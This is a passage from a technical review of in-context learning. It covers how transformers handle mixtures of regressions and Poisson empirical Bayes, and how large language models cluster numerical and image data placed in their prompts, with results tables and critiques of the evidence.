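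If all the vectors are equally likely, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is $\hat w^\top x$, with

$$\hat w=\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_jw_j,\qquad p_j=\operatorname{softmax}_j\Big(-\frac1{2\sigma^2}\sum_i(w_j^\top x_i-y_i)^2\Big)$$

The $p_j$ are responsibilities for the whole prompt. In the experiments, the vectors have 20 entries and length $\sqrt{20}$, so the squared distance between two random ones is about 40. With unit noise, each example lowers a wrong vector's score by 20 on average relative to the right one. A few examples are usually enough to identify the component, whereas ordinary least squares needs 20 to determine the coefficients.

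Pathak and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on mixtures of 5 and 20 components. With noisy outputs, the transformers' error matched or nearly matched that of the optimal predictor and was well below that of least squares. When training was limited to between 15,000 and 60,000 prompts, the transformer came close to the best algorithm designed for this mixture model. They also measured the squared distance between the transformer's predictions and those of six candidate methods. The optimal predictor with the true vectors was the closest in every setting they tried.

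Rescaling the coefficient vectors made both the transformer and the optimal predictor perform worse, as one would expect if the transformer had stored the original vectors. But the transformer was more sensitive than the optimal predictor to rescaled inputs, so it only approximates that predictor.

The paper also proves that a transformer can compute the optimal prediction exactly, with weights that contain the true vectors. Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions*, object that these vectors are unknown in practice. The assumption fits the experiments, where every training prompt used the same vectors and the network could learn them. But the network then only has to infer from the input which stored component applies, as in the work of D'Angelo and Flammarion. Pathak and colleagues left open the harder problem in which each prompt has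 a new mixture.

Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai construct a transformer that estimates the vectors from the prompt with a gradient version of EM. They also change the problem so that each example draws its own component. Earlier examples then don't help identify the component of the next one, and the best linear prediction uses the average vector $\sum_k\pi_kw_k$, which is zero for two equally likely vectors $w$ and $-w$.

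The main theorem bounds the distance from this best prediction by order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, when the vectors are far apart relative to the noise. Ordinary least squares on the prompt achieves the same rate without EM, because the output, averaged over the hidden component, is a linear function of the input with exactly those average coefficients.

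EM is useful for recovering the separate vectors, and a second theorem covers this for the pair $w$ and $-w$. When the signal is strong, the error is again of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ and the number of layers is proportional to $\log(n/d)$. When the signal is weak, the error grows to order $(d/n)^{1/4}$ and the number of layers to about $\sqrt{n/d}$. For $n/d=10{,}000$, ignoring constants, this gives roughly ten layers with a strong signal and a hundred with a weak one. The printed theorem bounds the distance to $w$ itself, but the bound makes sense only as the distance to whichever of $w$ and $-w$ is closer.

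Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai report that trained transformers did well in simulations and may outperform EM. Their proof about training covers only a single layer of linear attention, which passes over the examples once and so cannot perform EM's repeated updates.

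## Estimating an unknown prior from Poisson counts

Most of the mixtures so far have had a handful of components. Poisson empirical Bayes, a problem that statisticians have studied since the 1950s, allows infinitely many. Suppose each hockey player has an ability $\theta$, the average number of goals he would score in a season, and his actual number of goals $X$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\theta$. Abilities vary between players according to an unknown distribution $\pi$, the prior. The goal counts then come from the mixture

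$$f_\pi(x)=\int e^{-\theta}\,\frac{\theta^x}{x!}\,\pi(d\theta)$$

with one component for every possible ability. The task is to estimate every player's $\theta$ from the counts alone. Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025), in *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, trained small transformers to do this. They measure success by regret, which is the mean squared error of the estimates minus the error of someone who knows $\pi$.

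### Two classical estimators

Someone who knows the prior would use the posterior mean. Multiplying the Poisson probability of $x$ by $\theta$ gives $(x+1)$ times the Poisson probability of $x+1$, so

$$\mathbb E[\theta\mid X=x]=(x+1)\,\frac{f_\pi(x+1)}{f_\pi(x)}$$

The posterior mean depends on the prior only through the probabilities of two neighbouring counts. Herbert Robbins proposed replacing these probabilities with observed frequencies, which gives the estimate $(x+1)\,N(x+1)/N(x)$, where $N(x)$ is the number of players with $x$ goals. The table shows this estimate for 100 invented players. The last column gives the posterior mean under a simple prior that fits the counts fairly well, with 80 per cent of players at an ability of 0.7 and 20 per cent at 3.5.

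| Goals $x$ | Players $N(x)$ | Robbins' estimate | Posterior mean under the two-point prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 28 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.00 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.23 |
| 5 | 1 | 18.00 | 3.44 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 3.49 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 3.50 |

Robbins' estimates are sensible up to three goals. Players who didn't score get 0.70 instead of 0, because many of them were just unlucky. Above three goals, the estimates become unreliable. The player with five goals gets an estimate of 18, and the best scorer, with eight goals, gets 0 because nobody scored nine. Jabbour (2025), in *Transformers as Empirical Bayes Estimators*, lists the faults: the ratio is noisy for large counts, it is zero whenever $N(x+1)$ is zero, and the estimates can fall as the count rises, which the true posterior mean never does.

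The nonparametric maximum-likelihood estimator (NPMLE) avoids these faults by estimating the prior first. It picks the distribution $Q$, among all distributions, that maximises $\prod_i f_Q(X_i)$, then computes the posterior means under that distribution. The two-point prior in the table only roughly approximates the maximiser, but the estimates still rise smoothly, and the gaps in the counts no longer matter.

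*Empirical Bayes via ERM and Rademacher complexities* (2023) points out that finding the best prior is an infinite-dimensional convex problem, so it has no bad local maxima of the kind that trap EM when the number of components is fixed. The same paper cites a proof that for some heavy-tailed priors the NPMLE achieves the best possible regret while Robbins' estimator fails. However, the NPMLE is slow.

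### Training on random priors

Each training input has 512 counts. The loss is the squared error between the network's outputs and the true means, so the training is supervised, as it was for TGMM. Half the inputs use a "neural" prior, which passes random numbers through four small random networks and usually gives a few smeared clusters. The other half use a Dirichlet process, which repeats earlier values of $\theta$ at random. With the chosen setting, 512 draws contain about 120 distinct values. All means lie between 0 and 50.

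The two selected networks have 18 and 24 layers, a width of 32 and about 25,600 parameters each, roughly a hundredth as many as TGMM. They are this small because, apart from the normalisation layers, the first half of the layers share one set of weights and the second half share another. The networks receive no information about the order of the counts, since order is irrelevant here.

Teh and colleagues then tested the networks on other input lengths and on two kinds of prior absent from training. One was the worst-case prior, the distribution on $[0,50]$ for which the best estimator's error is largest. The other puts random weights on an evenly spaced grid. The table shows the input lengths at which each network had significantly lower average regret than the NPMLE.

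| Test prior | Lengths tested | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, as in training | 128 to 2,048 | 128 to 1,024 | 128 to 1,024 |
| Worst case | 128 to 2,048 | 128 to 1,024 | 128 to 512 |
| Random weights on a grid | 512 to 2,048 | all | all |

On the grid priors, the networks' regret was at most half that of the NPMLE. But the NPMLE improves faster with more data, and at 2,048 counts it beat both networks on the worst-case prior.

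All these test priors stay within the range of the training priors, which gives the networks useful information. To measure the effect, Teh and colleagues trained two more networks on priors with a random upper limit between 10 and 150. On neural priors with the original limit, the new networks' regret was 18.5 and 23.4 per cent higher, but still below the NPMLE's at 512 counts.

The transformers were also about a hundred times faster than the NPMLE, which took 110 seconds for 192 inputs of 512 counts and 290 seconds for inputs of 2,048. Some of this gap may come from the implementation. The likelihood depends on the data only through the frequencies $N(x)$, so a program that grouped equal counts would have fewer than a hundred terms at either length. An estimator that fits an increasing function directly, without estimating a prior, was about as fast as the transformers. Its regret on the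 neural priors at 512 counts was 5.58, which was lower than the 14.8 from using each count as its own estimate but higher than the regret of the transformers or the NPMLE.

### Goals, hits and words

The networks also made predictions on real data without further training. For hockey, they predicted each player's goals in one season from his goals in the season before, over 29 National Hockey League seasons. For baseball, they predicted the rest of a season from its first fifth for batters and its first sixth for pitchers. For nearly 18,000 books, they predicted word counts in the rest of each book from the counts in roughly its first 2,000 words. The table gives the average reduction in root-mean-square error relative to using each count as its own estimate.

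| Data | Robbins | NPMLE | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey, all players | −30.6% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Hockey, defenders | −19.5% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Baseball, batting | −32.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Baseball, pitching | −21.7% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Books | −4.6% | 10.8% | 10.4% | 11.4% |

The transformers never beat the NPMLE by as much as one percentage point, partly because the error includes luck in the later counts, which no method can predict. Their lead is statistically significant for baseball and for hockey defenders and centres, but not for wingers or all hockey players together. On the books, the 18-layer network does significantly worse than the NPMLE, and the 24-layer network's advantage is not significant. When measured by absolute error, however, the 18-layer network is the best of the three on the books, and the 24-layer network is worse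 than the NPMLE. The practical case for the transformer on these data is therefore more about speed than accuracy.

### A proof that regret can vanish

Teh and colleagues prove that one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network can approximate Robbins' estimator as closely as desired, provided that it caps large estimates. Each token holds its count as a one-hot vector. A token with count $x$ attends to the tokens with the same count and, with $x+1$ times the weight, to those with count $x+1$. The share of its attention that goes to its own count is

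$$z=\frac{N(x)}{N(x)+(x+1)\,N(x+1)}$$

and Robbins' estimate equals $1/z-1$, which the feed-forward network computes. For the players with one goal in the table, $z=28/(28+30)=0.483$ and the estimate is 1.07, as before. A second theorem covers the NPMLE with a cap on large counts, but it relies on a general result about approximating continuous functions and gives no explicit weights.

As a corollary of the known guarantees for the two classical estimators, for any $\epsilon>0$ there are a transformer and a length $N$ such that the transformer's regret is at most $\epsilon$ for every prior supported on $[0,\theta_{\max}]$ and every input of at least $N$ counts. The upper limit $\theta_{\max}$ must be known, and a smaller $\epsilon$ may need a larger network.

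Like the proofs for EM, this is only an expressivity result, and it can't explain the experiments. A network that copied Robbins' estimator would make the same errors, and on most of the synthetic tests that estimator ranked below the baseline of using each count as its own estimate.

### What the probes found

To find out what the trained networks compute, Teh and colleagues fitted a separate probe to the activations after every layer. Each probe consists of a normalisation step, a linear map and a fixed nonlinear function (GELU), so it is slightly more flexible than a linear probe. They probed each token for the frequency $N(x)$, which Robbins' estimator needs, and for the NPMLE's fitted probability of the count, $f_{\hat\pi}(x)$. For comparison, they also probed for the count $x$ itself.

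They plot the probes' accuracy as $R^2$, the share of a quantity's variance that the probe explains, but don't give numerical values. In the 18-layer network, the probes recover $x$ easily at every layer, but their accuracy for the other two quantities declines with depth. The results for the 24-layer network are similar. Teh and colleagues conclude that the transformers work differently from both classical estimators and instead learn the Bayes estimator. Jabbour more cautiously calls it unlikely that the transformers implement either classical estimator.

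The probes alone are weak evidence for this. In the hand-built network that computes Robbins' estimator, a token after the attention layer contains $z$, which depends only on the ratio of two frequencies. If $N(x)$ and $N(x+1)$ both doubled, $z$ would stay the same, so no probe could reliably recover $N(x)$ from that token. The test could therefore fail on a network built to compute Robbins' estimator. Probing for $z$, or for Robbins' estimate itself, would have been a fairer test.

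A network can also encode a quantity in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. Jabbour notes that in earlier work on regression by Akyürek and colleagues, a two-layer network recovered the relevant quantities better than a linear probe did. And a network might use frequencies in its early layers and overwrite them later, which would produce the same decline with depth. The decline is harder to explain if the network refines its estimate of the prior layer by layer, because one would then expect $f_{\hat\pi}(x)$ to become easier to recover with depth.

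Success would not have settled the matter either, because a probe shows that information is available but not whether the network uses it. The probes recover $x$ at every layer, for example, but that could be because skip connections carry the input forward. Testing whether the network uses the information requires altering the activations and observing the output.

The networks' predictions are better evidence that they don't use the classical methods. The transformers do much better than Robbins' estimator, so they cannot be computing it in its plain form. On the grid priors, their regret is at most half the NPMLE's, so they cannot be reproducing its estimates there. They could still be computing similar intermediate quantities and correcting the result. Other methods might need neither quantity. For example, Smart and colleagues interpret attention as estimating posterior means directly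 from samples, without an explicit model of the density.

### Why random priors prepare a network for new ones

A follow-up paper supports the Bayesian interpretation and explains why the networks cope with unfamiliar priors. As in the learned-prior reading of TGMM, the target of training is a posterior mean, here with the prior itself drawn at random. Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, show that this estimator can work well even on priors unlike the typical training ones. They generate each training prior by placing $k$ points uniformly on $[0,A]$ and giving them random weights, with $k$ proportional to $\log n/\log\log n$ for $n$ counts. Whatever the true prior on that interval, the regret is then at most

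$$C\,\frac{\log^3 n}{n\,(\log\log n)^2}$$

where $C$ depends on $A$ and on the constant used to set $k$. This is within a factor of $\log n$ of the best rate that any estimator can guarantee.

Every other count in the input carries information about the prior. To estimate $\theta_i$, the Bayesian method averages the candidate priors, weighting each by how well it explains the other counts, and uses the result as its prior for $X_i$. With more data, the distribution of counts predicted by this average approaches the true one. This only requires that the random priors put enough probability near every possible true prior. Cannella and colleagues prove the same rate for Gaussian noise with unit variance.

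The theorem assumes that the transformer closely approximates this Bayesian estimator. The paper also proves that $\exp(O(\log^2 n/\log\log n))$ training inputs are enough for the best order-independent function. For 512 counts, that would be about 1.7 billion inputs if the hidden constant were 1. In practice, a 24-layer network trained on priors with $k=10$ points beat the NPMLE at 512 counts on both the neural and grid priors, although its training included neither kind. Cannella and colleagues also prove that when $A$ is an integer of at least 3, some other estimator does at least as well as the NPMLE on every prior and better on some.

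They also explain why the networks improve less on long inputs. Since the networks use softmax attention and ignore order, each output depends only on the token's own count and the proportions of the different counts. Repeating an input four times therefore leaves the estimates unchanged. A network trained on $n$ counts and given $n_{\text{test}}$ behaves as though it had raised the likelihood to the power $n/n_{\text{test}}$. If it was trained on 512 counts, an input of 2,048 affects the choice between priors only as much as 512 counts would. The longer input's proportions are more accurate, so regret can still fall, but the upper bound on regret levels off at the rate set by the training length. The NPMLE has no such limit, which fits its better results at 2,048.

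Cannella and colleagues tested this account on problems where they could compute the Bayesian answer exactly. They trained each network on only 2, 5 or 10 candidate priors, chosen so that even the Bayesian estimator could not do well on all of them. On data from these priors, the differences between the networks' estimates and the Bayesian ones were small compared with the regret. On inputs longer than those in training, the networks' estimates most closely matched Bayesian estimates computed with the likelihood raised to a power of about $n/n_{\text{test}}$, as predicted.

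The networks match the Bayesian estimator even when that estimator has large regret. This is stronger evidence that they are Bayesian than good accuracy would be, because most sensible methods would have made different errors. The match on longer inputs adds less evidence, since the architecture largely guarantees it once a network is Bayesian at the training length. These networks also had an easier task than the original ones, because with two candidate priors they only had to choose between stored alternatives, as in the regression mixtures of Pathak and colleagues.

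## Asking pre-trained language models to cluster data in the prompt

Every network described so far was trained on the kind of task it later solved, so Shen and colleagues' objection to drawing conclusions about language models from such networks still applies. Wang, Ren and Wilson (2025), in *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models*, tested language models directly by putting unlabelled points in the prompt and asking for cluster labels.

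### Numbers written as text

The prompt contains the data as a list of lists, with every coordinate rounded to two decimal places, so two points in the plane become [[-3.12, 4.50], [7.08, -1.33]]. It also specifies the number of clusters and that the output should be only a list of integers, one label per point. In the synthetic studies, a point was usually a single token. Here, the tokeniser splits each coordinate into several tokens, such as a minus sign and groups of digits, and the model has to infer the magnitudes from these.

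Each data set has 10 to 50 points in two to five clusters, in one to four dimensions. The coordinates of the cluster centres are drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. The points scatter around them according to a t-distribution, whose degrees of freedom control how common extreme values are. The distribution is practically Gaussian with 100 degrees of freedom, but with 1 degree of freedom and unit scale, about 6 per cent of the points lie more than 10 units from their centre in any given coordinate.

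Accuracy is the share of correct labels under the best matching of cluster names, which raises the score of random labels. Wang and colleagues give no chance level, but a calculation for these sample sizes puts it at about 58 per cent with two clusters and 45 per cent with three.

### Accuracy compared with k-means

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for three clusters in three dimensions. Meta made the Llama models, whose names include the number of parameters in billions, and OpenAI made GPT-4o.

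| Degrees of freedom | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 68 | 86 | 89 | 95 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 87 | 90 | 94 | 96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 45 | 47 | 47 | 46 | 47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 47 | 46 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55 | 60 | 61 | 65 | 64 |

The two smallest models perform at chance whatever the shape of the clusters. GPT-4o clearly outperforms k-means only when the tails are very heavy. At 1.5 degrees of freedom its lead is within the statistical error, and on nearly Gaussian data it is no better than k-means. Wang and colleagues also tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and the GPT-4.1 series, but they show those results only in plots. They report that GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 outperform k-means on heavy-tailed data in higher dimensions.

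Heavy tails hurt k-means because it minimises squared distances. Given twenty points near −5, twenty near 5 and one at 1,000, k-means with two clusters puts the outlier in one cluster and the remaining forty points in the other. A language model that keeps the two groups apart is therefore not using k-means. But k-means is the only classical method in the numerical comparison, and it is a weak baseline for such data. A mixture of t-distributions fitted by EM would be much stronger. When the clusters are skewed (lognormal) instead of heavy-tailed, GPT-4o outperforms k-means in only one of nine settings, by one percentage point.

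Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on two nearly Gaussian clusters falls from 77 per cent in one dimension to 71 per cent in three, although the problem should get easier because the centres lie further apart. Two centres fall within 2 units of each other in 19 per cent of one-dimensional data sets, but in less than half a per cent of three-dimensional ones. The model may be struggling to read longer rows of numbers rather than to separate clusters. Wang and colleagues also found that small models give non-trivial answers only with few clusters and few dimensions. On harder data, these models guess or return the wrong number of clusters. Without instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, they cannot do the task.

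### Clusters in the attention matrix

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores an average of 74 per cent on two nearly Gaussian clusters in one to three dimensions. This may be no better than giving every point the same label. Wang and colleagues draw the cluster sizes at random but do not say how. If every split into two non-empty clusters were equally likely, that baseline would also score about 74 per cent.

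They then looked for better information inside the model. At each layer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads, and then over all token pairs with one token from each of two data points. This gave a matrix with one row and one column per point. If point $i$ occupies 8 tokens and point $j$ occupies 7, their entry is the mean of 56 weights. When they sorted the matrix by true cluster, the middle layers showed blocks, because points attended more to earlier points in their own cluster. The attention from the output labels to the data showed no such pattern.

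To measure how much the blocks reveal, Wang and colleagues treat the matrix as a table of similarities and apply spectral clustering. This standard algorithm finds groups from the eigenvectors of a similarity matrix and differs from the moment-based spectral method for mixtures. An earlier network, in *Attention-Based Clustering: Learning a Kernel from Context* (2020), also produced similarities for this purpose, but it was trained on clustering tasks. The next table gives percentage accuracy for two clusters, averaged over one to three dimensions.

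| Degrees of freedom | Prompted answer | Attention, layer 23 | Attention, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 69 | 73 |
| 2 | 70 | 75 | 78 |
| 5 | 73 | 80 | 82 |
| 100 | 74 | 84 | 85 |

The often-quoted 85 per cent is the accuracy of the best layer, which can't be identified this way without the true labels. Choosing the layer this way matters little for nearly Gaussian clusters, where always using layer 23 gives 84 per cent. It matters more for heavy-tailed clusters, where layer 23 is only about two points more accurate than the prompted answer. If Wang and colleagues chose layer 23 after seeing the results, even the layer 23 figures are slightly too high.

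The attention similarities also produce worse clusters than the plain coordinates. In three dimensions, k-means scores 75 per cent with 1 degree of freedom and 99 per cent with 100, while layer 23 scores 68 and 85 per cent. The attention matrix contains information about the clusters, but less than k-means extracts from the coordinates.

Part of the loss may come from causal attention, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The similarity of two points therefore depends only on how much the later one attends to the earlier one. The second point in the list can attend only to the first and itself, and Wang and colleagues note that it always attends strongly to the first, whether or not they are similar. To compensate, they scale each row of the attention matrix so that its entries average 1, but the accidental link between the first two points can still be almost as strong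 as a genuine one. If 90 per cent of the second point's attention goes to the first, that entry becomes 1.8. If a later point spreads its attention evenly over its own cluster, and that cluster makes up half of the points so far, the entries for that cluster are 2. In a list of 50 points, 48 later rows can correct the accidental link, but in a list of 10 there are only eight.

Causal attention also limits what the model can compute before it answers. In the constructions for EM and Lloyd's algorithm, every token can attend to every other, so each point's token can store its responsibilities or its cluster. In a causal model, the first point's tokens cannot attend to any later point at any layer, so they cannot contain its cluster membership. Only the output tokens can attend to the whole data set. Repeating the list in the prompt would give each point in the second copy access to all the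 data.

The blocks also don't show that the model uses these similarities when it answers, and the same caution applied to Teh and colleagues' probes. As the identity-weight layers showed, attention can favour similar vectors without any training on clustering, so points with similar digits might produce blocks even if the model isn't clustering them. *Deja Vu* (2023), a paper on making language models faster, had already proposed that attention heads perform mean-shift clustering on tokens. Its evidence was the similarity between the formulas for attention and mean-shift, along with some attention patterns from an ordinary sentence. A more direct test of whether the model uses the blocks would be to disrupt them and see whether the labels change.

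### Fine-tuning on synthetic clusters

Wang and colleagues next fine-tuned the three Llama models on about 100,000 synthetic data sets with correct labels. They used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. The training distributions had 1, 2, 5 or 100 degrees of freedom. Accuracy for three clusters in three dimensions rose sharply, including at 1.5 degrees of freedom, which was not in the training data:

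| Degrees of freedom | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 1B | 83 | 91 | 89 | 95 | 96 |
| Fine-tuned 3B | 89 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 98 |
| Fine-tuned 8B | 91 | 95 | 95 | 99 | 98 |

The fine-tuned models again improve most over k-means on heavy-tailed data. Like TGMM, they benefit from what they learned about typical tasks in training, including how far outliers tend to fall from the rest of the data. On lognormal clusters, which none of them trained on, the 8B model beats k-means in eight of nine settings, though most of the differences are within two standard errors.

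Training minimises the usual next-token loss on the labels. Arbitrary cluster names are less of a problem here than in the loss printed for TGMM, because the model writes its labels one at a time and conditions each one on those before it. If the names are random, the model can only guess the label of the first point in a cluster, but it can reuse that label for every later point in the same cluster. For well-separated clusters, the unavoidable loss is $\log K!$ per data set, about 1.8 for three clusters, regardless of the number of points.

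This also makes the training task easier than it looks, because the earlier labels are correct during training and the model can label a point by copying from a similar point already labelled. When the model generates its own answer, it may copy an early mistake to later points. After fine-tuning, labels attend to earlier labels from the same cluster, which they didn't do before, and this fits the copying explanation.

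In one dimension, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the 8B model's answers on two nearly Gaussian clusters from 77 to 94 per cent, but spectral clustering of its attention stayed at 79 per cent even at the best layer. The model must therefore use something that the averaged attention between data points doesn't capture, such as individual heads or the attention of the labels.

Wang and colleagues also shuffled each data set five times. On heavy-tailed data with 1 degree of freedom, two clusters and three dimensions, GPT-4o's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across shuffles, compared with 4 for both k-means and the fine-tuned 8B model. On nearly Gaussian data, the standard deviation was at most 1 point for every method. GPT-4o's answers on heavy-tailed data therefore depend noticeably on the order of the points. Training on shuffled copies of the data reduced this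 dependence.

### Clustering images by a stated criterion

The same procedure works with a model that accepts images. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to group photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and tested it on classes absent from training. To fit up to 30 images into one prompt, they averaged neighbouring patches, which cut each image from 729 tokens to 169, 81 or 9. The comparison includes *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (Kwon, Park and colleagues, 2024), which turns images into text captions before a language model groups them. Accuracies are in per cent.

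| Method | ImageNet, 2 clusters | ImageNet, 5 clusters | Plant leaves | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on image features | 89 | 78 | 94 | 86 |
| Kwon and colleagues | 90 | 74 | 67 | 73 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82 | 78 | 85 | 79 |
| Fine-tuned, 81 tokens per image | 98 | 85 | 82 | 79 |

Fine-tuning helps greatly on new ImageNet classes, and even with five clusters, although training used at most four. But k-means is still the best method on leaves and satellite images.

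A prompt can also state what to group by. The same animal photographs could be grouped by colour or by species, and k-means doesn't accept an instruction about which to use. Wang and colleagues trained a model on groupings by object, colour, pattern, shape and texture, and compared it with the model trained only on object groupings. They tested both on ImageNet and on photographs of people grouped by action, mood or location.

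| Method | Colour | Pattern | Shape | Texture | Action | Mood | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 66 | 62 | 76 | 79 | 80 | 71 | 78 |
| Kwon and colleagues | 70 | 76 | 70 | 69 | 94 | 76 | 75 |
| Trained on several criteria | 81 | 93 | 83 | 86 | 96 | 77 | 77 |
| Trained on objects only | 71 | 65 | 73 | 83 | 96 | 78 | 86 |

Training on criteria raised accuracy a good deal for colour and pattern. The 93 per cent for pattern partly reflects recognition, though, because that category has only two values and both appeared in training. On the photographs of people, the model that never trained on criteria did as well or better. Wang and colleagues suggest that it infers the objective from the images. If so, these tests don't measure how well a model follows the stated criterion. Asking for two different groupings of the same images would test that, but Wang and colleagues give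 only examples of this, without scores.

### Word meanings and unfamiliar numbers

A model that clusters images or text relies mostly on knowledge from training. To sort "trout, oak, salmon, birch" into two groups, it needs to know what the words mean, and it could sort any one of them without seeing the rest. But to assign a point such as (3.12, −2.70) to a cluster, it has to compare that point with others. Only this second kind of problem resembles inference in a mixture model.

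Xiao, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *CLUBench* how much learned meaning contributes to clustering. They ran ordinary k-means on embeddings of five text collections, which are the vectors a pre-trained model assigns to the texts. Average accuracy was 42 per cent with embeddings from BERT, an early language model, 70 per cent with Llama 3 and 79 per cent with an OpenAI embedding model. The clustering algorithm was the same each time, so the improvement came from the embeddings. They also warn of leakage, because an image model trained on ImageNet has already learned the classes used to score clustering on ImageNet.

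Studies of text clustering therefore give only indirect evidence about whether transformers find hidden components. For example, in *Large Language Models Enable Few-Shot Clustering*, Viswanathan, Gashteovski and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language model could amplify an expert's guidance on how to group texts. A model could succeed at this using only its knowledge of the language.

### Newer models on real tables

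Xiao and colleagues also gave six small numerical tables to three models from 2025. They included the rows and the number of clusters in the prompt, and asked for labels without code or explanation. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Data set | k-means | Spectral clustering | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| echocardiogram | 87 | 92 | 59 | 75 | 93 |
| world12d | 82 | 92 | 50 | 49 | 22 |
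| hepatitis | 78 | 84 | 71 | 53 | 54 |
| zoo | 81 | 79 | 38 | 57 | 26 |
| spectf_heart | 74 | 76 | 89 | 53 | 50 |
| image_segmentation | 67 | 74 | 100 | 79 | 17 |
| Average | 78 | 83 | 68 | 61 | 44 |

A language model has the best score on three data sets, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of promise. The perfect score on image_segmentation is suspect. That table has 210 rows, 30 in each of seven classes. If the rows were in class order, a model could score 100 per cent by splitting the list into seven equal blocks, without using any of the values.

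DeepSeek's result on the same table also suggests that the models relied on row order. Its accuracy, normalised mutual information and adjusted Rand index match, to within 0.001, those of an answer that keeps four classes intact, merges two others and splits the last into 16 and 14 rows. A model could easily make these errors by misplacing the cuts in a sorted list, but it would be unlikely to make only these errors by comparing rows, since k-means confuses their classes a third of the time. The models might instead have memorised the table, which is public. Shuffling the rows would rule out the row-order explanation, and new data would rule out both. Row order is a less likely explanation for Llama 4's result on spectf_heart, because the published scores imply errors in both classes, which a single misplaced cut wouldn't produce.

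As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of a model released that year clustering raw numbers in its prompt. The detailed evidence about attention comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and newer models may do considerably better.

### Three routes to the same labels

A correct list of labels doesn't show how a model produced it. The model might compute the clusters in the forward pass, the single run through the layers that produces each token. Wang and colleagues ask for labels only, so the model has few other ways to find the clusters. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and can't record intermediate results anywhere except in the labels it has already written.

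A second route is to work through an algorithm in writing. *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025) reproduces an exam question that gives the members of three clusters after one k-means iteration and asks for the new centres, which a model can find by taking a few averages. *Clustering as Reasoning* (2026) designs prompts that make a language model imitate the assignment and update steps of k-means in its written reasoning. For 50 points and three clusters, each iteration requires 150 distance calculations, so ten iterations require 1,500, and an error in any of them can carry over into the next step. Success by this route demonstrates careful arithmetic but doesn't show whether attention layers cluster.

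On the third route, the model writes a k-means program and runs it. The model chooses only the method and settings, so its clustering is as accurate as k-means and fails on heavy-tailed data in the same way. An evaluation of a current assistant has to record whether the model could run code or reason before answering. GPT-5-mini, for example, can reason without showing it, so it may have reasoned before giving the labels even if the prompt forbids explanation.

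Many practical systems combine a language model with an explicit clustering algorithm. In *Universal Guideline-Driven Image Clustering via a Hybrid LLM Agent*, a model writes captions that follow the user's guideline, and a standard algorithm such as k-means groups the embedded captions. *Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints* (2026) uses a language model to supply constraints for k-means.

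In *Can a Vision-Language Model Tune Clustering In Context?*, Ranatunga, Goulart and Papalexakis (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B, a model that accepts images, look at plots and adjust k-means. They switched off the model's written reasoning and used five kinds of synthetic data: well-separated clusters, overlapping clusters, many small clusters and two kinds of noise.

First they showed the model pairs of clusterings and asked which was better. The reference answer came from the silhouette coefficient, which compares each point's average distance $a$ to its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

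$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The model's judgements agreed almost perfectly with this measure on the well-separated and overlapping clusters, and considerably less on the rest. When the model scored single plots from 1 to 10, its scores correlated strongly with the silhouette for the first two kinds of data, but the correlation was near zero for many clusters and uniform noise, and negative for Gaussian noise. Disagreement on noise doesn't necessarily show bad judgement, since noise has no correct clustering.

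In the main experiment, k-means clusters the data and the model scores a plot of the result. If the score is below 8, the model proposes a new number of clusters and a way of choosing the starting centres, and k-means runs again. Over 100 data sets, the final silhouette scores were close to those from an exhaustive search, though usually lower, and the loop stopped after fewer than five rounds on average. The exhaustive search needed 18 or 58 runs, but running k-means on a small data set takes far less computation than calling a 27-billion-parameter model. Ranatunga and colleagues also required at least two clusters, so the model could not answer that pure noise has no clusters, which would be the most sensible answer.

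## What pre-trained language models represent about the data in their context

Many researchers have proposed that a language model, as it processes a prompt, forms an estimate of whatever produced the data, holds it in its activations, and predicts from it. For clustering, the estimate would be something like a list of component means. The blocks that Wang and colleagues found in Llama's attention matrix could reflect such an estimate.

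The weakest evidence that a network has an internal model is behavioural, namely that its outputs match those of a procedure that has one. Finding the model's structure in the activations is better evidence, but as with the probes of Teh and colleagues, only altering the activations can show whether the network uses that structure. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "deployable" in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and "inert" if it doesn't. A "flexibly deployable" representation also works in contexts other than the one that produced it, such as a new task about the same data.

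### A hidden concept behind every prompt

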